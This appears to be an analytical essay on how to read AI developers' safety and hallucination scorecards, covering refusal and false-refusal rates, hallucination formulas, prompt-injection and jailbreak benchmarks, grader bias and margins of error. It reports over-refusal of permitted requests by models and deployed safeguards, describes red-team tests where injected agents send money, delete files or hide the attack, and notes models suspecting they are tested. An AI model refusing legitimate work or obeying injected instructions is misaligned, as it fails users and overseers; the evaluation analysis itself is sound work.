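Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, its programming agent, show how much a refusal rate alone can leave out. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 ten times on each of 49 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware, and 61 sensitive or harmless ones, such as requests to check a website for weaknesses. The table shows Anthropic's reported results with the product's standard instructions in place. The last column is 100 minus the published success rate.

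| Model | Malicious requests refused (%) | Permitted requests not helped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 97.35 | 3.48 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.73 | 13.93 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 95.10 | 1.80 |
| Opus 4.1 | 84.29 | 1.48 |

A chart of only the first column would make Haiku 4.5 look almost as good as Opus 4.5 and a little safer than Sonnet 4.5. The second column shows that Haiku 4.5 failed to help with about one permitted request in seven, while Sonnet 4.5 failed with fewer than one in fifty. In another test in the same card, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both refused all 150 malicious coding requests. That table has no column for harmless requests, so it doesn't show that the two models differ.

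Suppose 1,000 requests of these kinds include 20 malicious ones (an invented proportion). Haiku 4.5 would let through 0.7 malicious requests on average and refuse about 137 permitted ones. Sonnet 4.5 would let through 1.0 and refuse 18. For each extra malicious request it stopped, Haiku 4.5 would refuse about 365 more permitted ones. That might be justified if the malicious requests could lead to mass deaths, but hardly if they could lead only to clumsy spyware. Most of the permitted prompts in this test look suspicious, so the false refusal rate in ordinary work would be much lower.

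Making a model safer doesn't always make it less useful, but a chart of refusals alone doesn't show the effect on usefulness. The standard instructions in Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's refusals of malicious requests from 77.80% to 97.35%, and its help with permitted requests also rose, from 93.07% to 96.52%.

Meta's deployed system, which adds safeguards to the model, refused harmless cybersecurity questions nearly three times as often as the bare model. In Meta's April report on Muse Spark, the false refusal rate in cyber chat was 11.0% for the bare model and 30.3% for the deployed system in Instant mode. The deployed system also did slightly worse than the bare model on Meta's test of severe cyber misuse, so the extra refusals brought no visible benefit there. Some of the increase may come from the mode rather than the safeguards, and the safeguards may stop harm that the test doesn't cover.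 Still, the gap is large enough to matter in a scorecard that takes its refusal rate from the product and its false refusal rate from the bare model.

The rate at which a model helps with permitted requests also helps explain changes between documents. In the Sonnet 5 card, Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of malicious requests in Claude Code and helped with 94.84% of permitted ones. In the Opus 5 card, the same model's figures are 89.42% and 99.82%. Something in the setup seems to have made the model readier to help with both kinds of request, whereas the refusal rate alone would suggest that it had become less safe. Anthropic attributes such differences to updates to the test. But the figures for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 are the same in both cards, so either the update didn't affect every model or Anthropic didn't rerun them all. The change also affects the ranking, since Opus 4.8 refused more malicious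 requests than Sonnet 5 in the first card and fewer in the second.

Prompt-injection charts also need to show false-alarm rates, though few do. When Anthropic updated the safeguards for its browser products in February 2026, attacks succeeded slightly more often. The share of scenarios an attacker could break rose from 0.26% to 0.77% for Opus 4.6, and the two older models in the test also did slightly worse. The update would look like a mistake on a chart that showed only attack rates. But Anthropic also reported that the new safeguards raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic. Most customers would accept that trade, because people tend to switch off a filter that keeps interrupting them.

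### What to print for each kind of score

The minimum is different for each metric, since the attackers and the ways of gaming the score are different.

| Score | What a fair chart shows |
|---|---|
| Refusals | The refusal rate and the false refusal rate, side by side, for the same system in the same mode. The harmless requests should cover the same subject as the harmful ones. |
| Jailbreaks | The success rate for one attempt and for many, since a user can keep trying. The caption should say whether the attacker had a single message or a conversation, and whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive. False refusals belong here too. |
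| Indirect prompt injection | Rates at several values of k, in separate bars from direct attacks and jailbreaks. The caption should say where the attacks came from and which models they were developed against. The share of users' tasks that each model completed should appear beside the attack rate. |

If a developer has adaptive results that include rivals, it should put them on the chart next to the static ones, especially if the models rank differently. If it has none, the caption should limit the claim to recorded attacks. A developer that expresses its lead as a ratio should give the number of attempts in the same sentence. For Opus 4.5, this could have read "2.7 times at one attempt and 1.5 times at a hundred."

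## Checking hallucination metrics

Benchmarks use different formulas for hallucination, so two developers can test the same models on the same questions and each truthfully publish a chart in which its own model scores better.

### The formulas, with two invented models

Suppose a model takes a test of N questions, answers c correctly and i incorrectly, and abstains on a. Some tests also count p partly correct answers, such as "25" when the exact figure is 24.8. The table applies the usual formulas to two invented models on a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and abstains on 5. Model B gets 40 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 45. Neither gives partly correct answers.

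| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | i / N | 35% | 15% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | i / (c + p + i) | 36.8% | 27.3% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2c / (N + attempts) | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 87.5% | 25% |
| AA-Omniscience's net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | 25 | 25 |

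SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a model gets right and the share of its attempts that are right. For Model B these are 40% and 73%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so B's caution raises its score only a little. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes abstention under this score as "neither free nor fatal".

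Many recent claims about hallucination rely on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis built it from 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. The benchmark's hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the same formula.

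A's maker could therefore publish a chart of accuracy or F-scores, and B's maker a chart of hallucination rates. The models tie on the net score because A gives 20 more right answers than B and 20 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. If it does three times as much harm, A scores −45 and B scores −5. If it does half as much, A scores 42.5 and B scores 32.5.

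The formulas also reward guessing differently, which matters if a developer trains a model with one of them in mind. A guess can only raise accuracy. On average, it raises Model B's F-score if it has more than a 26% chance of being right, and the net score if that chance is above 50%. A guess never improves the hallucination rate, so a model that abstained on every question would get a perfect 0%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem in their net score, where such a model would have come fourth out of 36.

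A model's hallucination rate can even rise when it learns more. Suppose Model B learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to abstain on and still gets the same 15 wrong. Its rate rises from 25% to 37.5%, because the number of questions it doesn't get right falls from 60 to 40. The rate is therefore easiest to compare between models with equal accuracy. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had 39% accuracy in the original AA-Omniscience results, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions and Grok 4 about 39, so Grok 4 was clearly better on this test.

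The simplest remedy is for a chart to give each model's counts of correct, partly correct, wrong and abstained answers, so readers can calculate every measure in the table. Giving both accuracy and the hallucination rate is nearly as good. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the wrong answers as a share of all questions. The figures per hundred questions here were calculated this way.

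### Unsupported summaries

Vectara, which runs another well-known leaderboard, instead gives each model a set of documents to summarise and counts the summaries that contain claims the source document doesn't support. According to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*, the original leaderboard used about 831 news documents, and the hallucination rate was 100% minus the share of summaries consistent with their source. The leaderboard separately listed the share of documents each model agreed to summarise.

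Vectara's hallucination leaderboard measures whether a model sticks to the text it is given. A summary that adds a true fact from elsewhere counts as a hallucination, but one that repeats an error in the document does not. The rates tend to be much lower than those for difficult factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 3.3% on the leaderboard in July 2026, yet Jackson and colleagues had singled out a version of that model for its high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The Vectara result could be useful to a buyer who mostly needs documents summarised, and the AA-Omniscience result to one who mostly needs questions answered from memory.

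### One benchmark, three winners

Different models led on different AA-Omniscience metrics from the start. When Artificial Analysis (2025) announced the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%.

Haiku's result shows that a low hallucination rate can mean little without the accuracy figure. Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers than Opus, but a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. If partly correct answers are ignored, that share was about 58% for Haiku and 46% for Opus.

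Gemini 3 Pro came out the same week. In Google's launch table, it led on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA that Haas, Yona and colleagues built at Google (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025). It also ranked first on AA-Omniscience, with a net score of 13 against 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus. But its hallucination rate was 88%, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed the lead mainly to accuracy, on which Gemini beat Grok 4 by 14 points.

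The order of Google's table reverses on that last measure. GPT-5.1, one of the rivals in the table, had a positive net score, which means it gave more right answers than wrong ones. Its accuracy was at most 39%, so its hallucination rate can't have been much above 64%. The reversal matters for anyone who treats SimpleQA Verified as a hallucination test, but it doesn't refute Google's claim about factual accuracy, which AA-Omniscience supports.

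The 88% figure was also easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, explains the rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" and then reports Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 54%. The two figures can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. The model got about 40% of all questions wrong. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* was clearer about a similar figure, warning readers that a 91% hallucination rate for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash didn't mean the model was inaccurate.

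### Meta's "Hallucination" row

In its April 2026 scorecard for Muse Spark, Meta listed SimpleQA Verified under the heading "Hallucination", which Google had avoided doing. The row below it, headed "Miscalibration", uses Humanity's Last Exam. Calibration tests normally measure how far a model's stated confidence differs from how often it is right, so a lower score should be better in that row.

| Model | "Hallucination" (SimpleQA Verified, higher is better) | "Miscalibration" (lower is better) |
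|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.0 | 51.0 |
| Muse Spark | 70.8 | 50.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8 | 44.6 |

A reader who mistook the first column for a hallucination rate would think Gemini was the worst of the four, when it has the best score. More importantly, readers can't tell from the score how often a model states something false. If Meta used the benchmark's usual F-score, Opus 4.6 could have scored 51.0 by answering every question and getting 49% wrong, or by getting 40% right and 17% wrong and abstaining on the rest.

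The two rows rank the models in opposite orders. That is a good reason not to call Gemini the model that hallucinated least, but it isn't strong evidence that Gemini was the least trustworthy, because the rows use different questions and the differences in miscalibration are small. "Factual recall" would have been a better heading for the first row, with the share of wrong answers beside each score. The actual heading gave Meta no obvious advantage, since a rival came first.

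### Claims to the lowest rate

xAI's claim that Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on the market had better support than Meta's heading. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in April 2026, the two lowest rates belonged to versions of Grok 4.20, at 17% and 22%. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, so OpenAI could have claimed a win on the same questions.

By June, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. It has only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), so it can hardly know more about law and medicine than the leading models. It most likely achieved the low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

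A claim to the lowest hallucination rate therefore needs to exclude models that seldom answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) limits its claim to models above a certain score on the firm's general index of ability. A minimum accuracy would be more direct, because the index also includes tests of coding and office work.

### Standings at the end of 2026

The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), all from the same version of the test. The word in brackets is the reasoning effort. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

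| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | about 57 | about 12 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65 | 50 | about 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 11 | about 4.6 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 4 | about 2 | 46 |

Ranking the four models by hallucination rate exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. Anthropic could truthfully publish a chart showing Fable 5.2 as the most accurate, and Google could truthfully publish one showing Argon as the least prone to hallucinate. Fable's 57% hallucination rate makes it look unreliable, although it gets only about one question in eight wrong. Argon gets about one in fifty wrong, but it also gives far fewer right answers. If a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, Argon is the better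 choice on these questions. Otherwise, Fable is.

Google's two models show the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. Carbon's accuracy is 10 points higher than Argon's, but its hallucination rate is nearly three times as high. Most of that increase comes from Carbon giving more than twice as many wrong answers, and a small part comes from the formula, because Carbon leaves fewer questions without a correct answer. Carbon's net score is still 8 points higher.

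### Why Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%

Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on 30 September 2026, the day Google announced the model. By 28 October the rate was 4%. Accuracy had barely changed, from 50% to 48%, but wrong answers had fallen from about 7.5% of all questions to about 2%.

The most likely cause is a new set of questions. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark, which removed public questions and ones that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors. These changes could help a cautious model more than most. If a model answers only when it is confident, faulty questions or official answers may account for an unusually large share of its recorded errors. It would also tend to abstain on harder new questions where a less cautious model would guess.

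That explanation fits the figures, but it isn't proven. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50% between the two versions, and the average model's net score fell by 2 points while Argon's rose by 4. Artificial Analysis gave no reason specific to Argon. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google first gave Argon to selected partners and opened it to the public on 13 October, between the two results. Another possibility, then, is that Google changed the model or its settings for the wider release.

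Running the current Argon on the old questions would help separate the two causes. Until someone does that, the drop is no evidence that Google cut Argon's hallucinations by nearly three-quarters. A chart that put Argon's 4% beside a rival's rate from before 27 October would also be unfair, even if both bars were labeled "AA-Omniscience".

### How reasoning effort changed Carbon's rate

Carbon's 11% comes from a test at high reasoning effort. At medium effort its rate is 4%, the lowest on the December leaderboard and slightly below Argon's rate at high effort. Franzen's report that Carbon hallucinates more than Argon is therefore correct only for Carbon's high-effort setting. The summary of the leaderboard doesn't give Carbon's accuracy at medium effort, so it is unclear whether Carbon gained enough right answers at high effort to justify the extra wrong ones.

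Effort made much less difference to Fable 5.2. Its accuracy was 77% at high effort, 78% at the next level and 79% at the maximum. The share of wrong answers stayed at about 12% or 13%. As with prompt injection, the chart needs to show the effort setting.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, doesn't mention reasoning effort, though the figure matches the medium setting. The article describes Carbon as "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions", which suggests about one wrong answer for every 24 questions. But the rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right, and Voss adds that Carbon belongs to a group that got at least 45% right. Wrong answers were therefore at most about 2.3% of the total, or one question in 43. The article then compares the 4.2% with Vectara's rates for summaries, including 7% for GPT 5.4. Those rates count a different kind of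 error on a different kind of task, so the comparison doesn't show that Carbon is more reliable than GPT 5.4.

### Instructions and web search

The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience also depends partly on how well a model follows instructions. In the test, Artificial Analysis tells each model to answer only if it is confident, and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. Few users type anything like this, so a model might guess more in ordinary use. A developer that ran the same questions without the instruction would probably get higher rates.

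Neither AA-Omniscience nor SimpleQA Verified lets models search the web. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, confirms that this is still true of AA-Omniscience version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the error rate of a product that can look things up. If a launch chart compares a model tested with search to one tested without it, the gap between their scores mostly reflects the benefit of search.

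Results without search are still relevant to products that have it. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs some background knowledge to search efficiently, and that one that recognises the gaps in its knowledge can better decide when to search. They suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, with low accuracy and a low hallucination rate, may suit this kind of work. With search, a model that would otherwise abstain can look up the right answer, whereas one that is confidently wrong may never look. A low hallucination rate is therefore more valuable than the net score reflects, provided the model does search when it is unsure, which the benchmark doesn't test.

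Search can also introduce errors that these tests don't count. Voss cites research by First Page Sage that found that, on the three lowest-ranked platforms, the cited sources were wrong more often than the answers. A developer that advertises low hallucination with web search should report results with search on and off, and how often the cited sources support the answers.

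## Checking who ran and graded the test, and the margin of error

Anthropic and Meta both publish prompt-injection charts with Gray Swan's name on them. An outside tester makes a chart more believable, but how much more depends on what the tester did. The developer can still choose the attacks, run them, grade the results or decide whether to publish.

### How much control the developer keeps

The table ranks four arrangements, starting with the one that gives the developer the most control.

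| Arrangement | Who chooses the attacks | Who runs the test | Who decides on publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Developer | Developer | Developer | Meta's jailbreak tests of Muse Spark |
| Outside firm's test, arranged with the developer | Firm | Firm | Developer, for its own card | Gray Swan's ART tests of Opus 4.5 and Muse Spark |
| Joint benchmark | Firm, developers and government institutes | Firm or developer | Developer, for its own card | The indirect-injection benchmark in the Opus 5 card |
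| Test the developer doesn't know about | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider | Any test run through ordinary paid access |

An internal test can be very thorough because the developer has full access to its own model, but it can also involve choices that no outsider would make. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta used a version of Muse Spark without safety training to generate some of the jailbreaks for both Muse Spark and its rivals. Because the attacker was a version of Muse Spark, it might be unusually good at finding Muse Spark's weak points, or it might have the same blind spots, so it is hard to say which model this favoured.

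Outside firms differ in their independence too. Scale AI ran the FORTRESS jailbreak test on private questions and published the scores on its own leaderboard, so Meta couldn't easily have hidden them. However, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025 and doesn't mention this in its account of the test. Meta's Muse Spark came third of four, so there is no sign that the stake helped it.

An outside test before launch also lets the developer fix what the testers find. HandshakeAI, another firm, spent about 149 hours attacking Meta's product by hand, and 9 of its 58 attempts succeeded. After Meta made fixes, the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and only 2 succeeded. This is good safety practice, but a chart comparing the fixed product with rivals tested once would be unfair. Meta included no rivals in these results.

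### Where Gray Swan fits

Gray Swan's ART tests belong in the second row. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic calls the firm "an external research partner" and says it selected the attacks and measured the success rates. Gray Swan also ran its private benchmark on Muse Spark before launch and gave Meta the results.

The newer benchmark is in the third row because more organisations helped to build it, but Anthropic may have had a larger part in running it. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic writes "we organized a competition", "we selected 1,130 attacks" and "we evaluate Claude models". The passage is under the heading "External Red Teaming", so "we" could include Gray Swan. If it means only Anthropic, the company ran the comparison that its own model won. Anthropic could clarify this with one sentence in the card.

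*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors of the competition behind ART, which offered $171,800 in prizes. The UK institute and several AI developers also sponsored the later competition on indirect injection, which offered $40,000. Neither Anthropic nor Meta states in its account of the ART tests whether it paid Gray Swan to run them. Gray Swan also supplies Anthropic with Shade, its automated attacker, and hosts contests in which people attack Claude for prizes. These ties give Gray Swan a reason to please Anthropic, although it would also lose much of its value to every client if people stopped trusting its numbers.

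Developers decide what goes in their own cards, and neither company mentions committing in advance to publish its results. Meta did publish a bad result for Muse Spark, which had the highest attack success rate of the four models on ART at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. At 100 attempts, its rate was 66.6%, compared with 45.5% for the next worst model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Publishing this result is good evidence about Meta's conduct in this case, but readers still can't know what other tests a developer has arranged and left out.

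### What the government institutes did

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped to build the newer benchmark. Anthropic doesn't describe how they divided the work on its 28 scenarios. The best guide is the earlier competition that it builds on, for which Dziemian and colleagues list each organisation's part:

- Gray Swan hosted the competition, built the benchmark and wrote the paper.
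- Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design.
- Meta helped to develop the scenarios.
- The two institutes commented on the scoring and the scenarios.
- OpenAI commented on the paper.

If the newer benchmark followed the same pattern, the institutes advised on its design, but that doesn't mean either one ran the Opus 5 comparison or checked the numbers. They seem to have been more closely involved in the older ART competition, where they coordinated the judging and experts from the UK institute could rule on appeals.

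The company that proposed the earlier competition also made the model that came first. This deserves a mention beside any chart built on that work, but it isn't strong evidence of bias. Amazon also helped with the scenarios, yet its Nova 1 Premier was the second most vulnerable of 15 models when Gray Swan reran a selection of the successful attacks. Contestants saw random labels instead of model names, and Gray Swan gave both institutes the full competition data so they could check the results independently.

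### Training on the attacks

Gray Swan keeps most of the attacks private because a developer that has them can train its model to resist those particular attacks. But after the earlier competition, it gave each participating developer the data on attacks against that developer's own models and open-weight models (those anyone can download). If it did the same after the next competition, Anthropic received the attacks on Sonnet 4.6, which was a target. Anthropic marks Sonnet 4.6's score as not comparable, but it could have used those attacks to train Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Any other developer with a model in the competition would have had the same opportunity.

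The cards don't show whether this happened. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says its 129 browser environments are "never seen during training", but it doesn't say this about the Gray Swan benchmark or the coding and computer-use scenarios. Gray Swan withheld the ART scenarios from Anthropic, but Anthropic writes that "we selected" the newer attacks, so it is unclear whether that protection still applies. Both companies train against prompt injection in general. The Opus 4.5 card mentions training environments for it, and Meta writes that it is building automated attackers into its training.

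Memorised attacks are unlikely to explain all of Anthropic's lead. In the prize contest for Sonnet 5, people had to invent new attacks, and the Claude models still did far better than their rivals. A new contest is the best check for memorisation, because nobody can train on attacks that don't exist yet.

### Who marks the answers

Prompt injection is one of the easier behaviours to grade, because a program can often check whether the agent sent money or deleted a file. In the earlier competition, a program checked the agent's actions in 39 of the 41 scenarios. In most of them, a language model also judged the agent's final reply, mainly to check whether it hid the attack from the user.

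Jailbreak tests are harder to grade, and Meta's report shows how much the choice of grader can matter. Meta gave each model the same 600 harmful cybersecurity requests in two tests, without jailbreaks. It attributes the differences between the two sets of results mainly to using different models as judges. The table gives the percentage of requests each model helped with.

| Model | First test | Second test |
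|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.2 | 21.0 |

GPT-5.4's rate fell by a factor of seven while Opus 4.6's rose, so a reader can't correct for the change of judge by multiplying every score by the same number. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also swapped places in the ranking. Muse Spark came first and Opus 4.6 last with both judges, so those two positions are more believable than either set of scores.

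### The Petri comparison for Opus 4.5

Scoring broader misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user, depends even more on judgement. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared several developers' models using a development version of Petri, its open-source auditing tool. One model, the auditor, invents a situation from a short written instruction, plays the user, fakes any tool results and tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test. Other models then read the transcript and score it.

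Anthropic ran 362 of these investigations per model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as auditors. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored each transcript, and Anthropic averaged the three scores. Opus 4.5 led on the safety measures, and only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came close. Opus 4.5 also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested somewhat more often than other developers' models did, though in under 5% of transcripts.

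This design mainly limits the effect of favouritism by the grader. A model may give higher ratings to answers written in its own family's style, and in Anthropic's larger in-house audit a single Claude model did all the scoring. With three scorers, one scorer's bias has only a third of the effect. If Opus 4.1 scored Claude models 0.3 points too favourably and the other two were unbiased, the average would be off by 0.1. Using two auditors similarly limits the effect of one being better at provoking a particular family of models.

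Averaging can't remove a bias that all three scorers share. If they all rate unsafe answers as safe when the wording is polite and carefully qualified, whichever company trains its models to write that way will benefit. Printing the three scores separately would at least show whether the Gemini and GPT scorers also give Claude the highest score.

A larger problem is that Anthropic built Petri, including its scenarios and measures. It also ran a similar audit on Opus 4.5 throughout the later stages of training, so it had many chances to find and fix the kinds of failure that its own scenarios provoke. Rivals can download Petri and do the same, but their own lists of worrying behaviour may differ. The comparison would be much more convincing if OpenAI and Google each supplied a third of the scenarios, even with the same scorers.

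Anthropic also tested a snapshot from before the end of training. It discloses this and expects the released model to be much the same, perhaps slightly better on some measures and slightly more aware of being tested. That is plausible, but the chart gives direct evidence only about the snapshot, which customers can't use. After launch, Anthropic could have run the same 362 investigations on the final version and replaced the results.

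### How many successes are behind 0.2%

Even an independent test with a perfect grader has sampling error, because a different set of attacks would have given slightly different rates. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the chance of a single attack succeeding fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks, but neither the description nor the chart's caption says how many times each one was tried, and the published rates are consistent with either one run per attack or several. Anthropic did give the number of runs with its September results.

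If Anthropic tried each attack once, about 2 attacks succeeded against Opus 5, 6 against Opus 4.8 and 35 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals, the usual way to express sampling error, would then be about 0.02% to 0.6% for Opus 5, 0.2% to 1.2% for Opus 4.8 and 2.2% to 4.3% for Sol.

The gap between the two Claude models could easily be chance. If they were equally robust, successful attacks would split at least as unevenly as 2 to 6 about 29% of the time. Comparing the models attack by attack wouldn't rule out chance either. Even if both attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 also succeeded against Opus 4.8, the remaining four would all have succeeded against the same model, which happens by chance one time in eight. A test would need about 6,000 independent attacks on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 0.2% and 0.5%.

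These attacks are not independent, either. There are about 40 for each of the 28 scenarios, and if one attack succeeds in a scenario, another is more likely to succeed there too. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that accounting for such grouping can more than triple standard errors. With 40 attacks per scenario, a correlation of 0.2 between attacks in the same scenario is enough to triple the standard error. The 1,130 attacks would then provide about as much information as 127 independent ones.

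Dziemian and colleagues found that a successful attack often failed when they reran it on the same model, and they warn that a single run may be unreliable. Running each attack several times would help with this, but it wouldn't add scenarios, and the small number of scenarios is the bigger limitation here.

### Which of Opus 5's leads survive

Readers can check the success rates within fifteen attempts without knowing the number of runs. Meta explains that on ART, Gray Swan calculates the chance of success for each target, then averages across targets. If the newer benchmark treats its 28 scenarios the same way, each scenario can add at most 3.6 percentage points to the average, and Opus 5's rate of 2.0% is a little over half of that.

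The table converts the other rates in the same way. The last column gives a rough 95% margin of error for the gap, on the pessimistic assumption that attackers break a given scenario either every time or never. The calculation doesn't account for all the models facing the same scenarios; doing so would usually make the margin smaller.

| Model | Rate within 15 attempts (%) | Equivalent in broken scenarios, of 28 | Gap from Opus 5 (points) | Margin (points) |
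|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | ± 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | ± 9.9 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5 | 4.6 | 14.5 | ± 14.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 | 5.6 | 18.0 | ± 15.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4 | 8.5 | 28.4 | ± 17.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9 | 12.3 | 41.9 | ± 19.1 |

Opus 5's lead over all three GPT-5.6 models holds even under this strict treatment. Its lead over Muse Spark falls just short, but would probably hold if checked with the scenario-by-scenario results, which Anthropic could publish without revealing any attacks. The leads over Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 don't hold, so this chart alone can't support the claim that Opus 5 is the most robust model evaluated. The adaptive tests in the same card are much better evidence that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8. The order of the rivals is also uncertain, since Muse Spark and Sol are only about one scenario apart.

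Ratios are especially sensitive to small changes in the results. If attackers had fully broken one more scenario against Opus 5, its rate would have been about 5.6%, and Muse Spark's rate would have been about three times as high instead of eight times.

### Which charts print intervals

Anthropic prints 95% intervals on the Petri charts and on its in-house audit of Opus 4.5. In the Opus 5 card, it gives them for conversations about elections, where Opus 5 scored 91% ± 4 and Mythos 5 scored 93% ± 5. The caption of the prompt-injection chart mentions none. Anthropic bolds the best score in many other tables and warns in the caption that this ignores the margin of error, but most readers will notice the bold type first.

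Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that an extra safeguard appeared to raise Opus 5's failure rate in computer use from 0.39% to 0.43%, but explains that the difference was one attempt in 2,800 and "not distinguishable from noise". It should have applied the same caution to the fall from 0.5% to 0.2%.

Meta's general rule is to report 95% intervals, which it calculates by repeatedly resampling the questions, and usually the model's answers, and measuring how much the score varies. The detailed tables for cyber jailbreaks and false refusals include these intervals, but the scorecard at the front omits them and prints the best score in each row in bold. In one row, Muse Spark ranks first because it wrongly refused 6.8% of harmless agent tasks, compared with 6.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both figures have a margin of about four points, so the two models are statistically tied.

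Meta's confidence intervals support its largest lead. Cyber jailbreaks worked on 9.0% of requests to Muse Spark, with an interval from 6.8% to 11.7%, and the lowest rival interval starts at 28.0%. But confidence intervals cover only sampling error, not errors from a biased grader or unequal test settings.

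## Comparing a chart's ordering with later independent tests

If Opus 4.5 is harder to hijack than Gemini 3 Pro, independent tests should rank the two models in the same order. Gray Swan, Cisco and university researchers have published rankings since Opus 4.5 launched. None of them aimed to measure how often later tests reverse a launch chart's ordering, but their results are enough for a small count. The count covers only prompt injection, and most of its model pairs have not yet been independently tested.

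### How to pair the models

1. Pair the new model with each named rival in the chart. Two models from the same developer don't count as a pair.
2. Look for later tests of both models, in the same versions and on the same kind of behaviour. The tester should be someone other than the developer that published the chart.
3. Mark the pair "confirmed" if the later test gives the same order, "reversed" if it gives the opposite order and "tied" if the gap is within the margin of error. If no later test covers both models, mark the pair "untested".
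4. Note any difference in safeguards, reasoning, number of attempts or type of attacker, because each of these can change the order by itself.

The Opus 4.5 chart gives two headline pairs, Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3 Pro. It also includes Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so pairing every Claude model with every rival gives six. The four extra pairs add less evidence than four independent comparisons would, because if Gemini 3 Pro is unusually weak, it will lose to all three Claude models for the same reason.

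Tests by a competitor count under these rules, as long as the reader knows who ran them. They can be the best evidence available, since a company has little reason to exaggerate a rival's lead over its own model.

### Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition

Dziemian and colleagues published their results in March 2026, four months after the launch, but contestants carried out the attacks around the time of the launch. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the 13 models, which included GPT-5.1. Contestants still broke 13 of 37 scenarios at least once.

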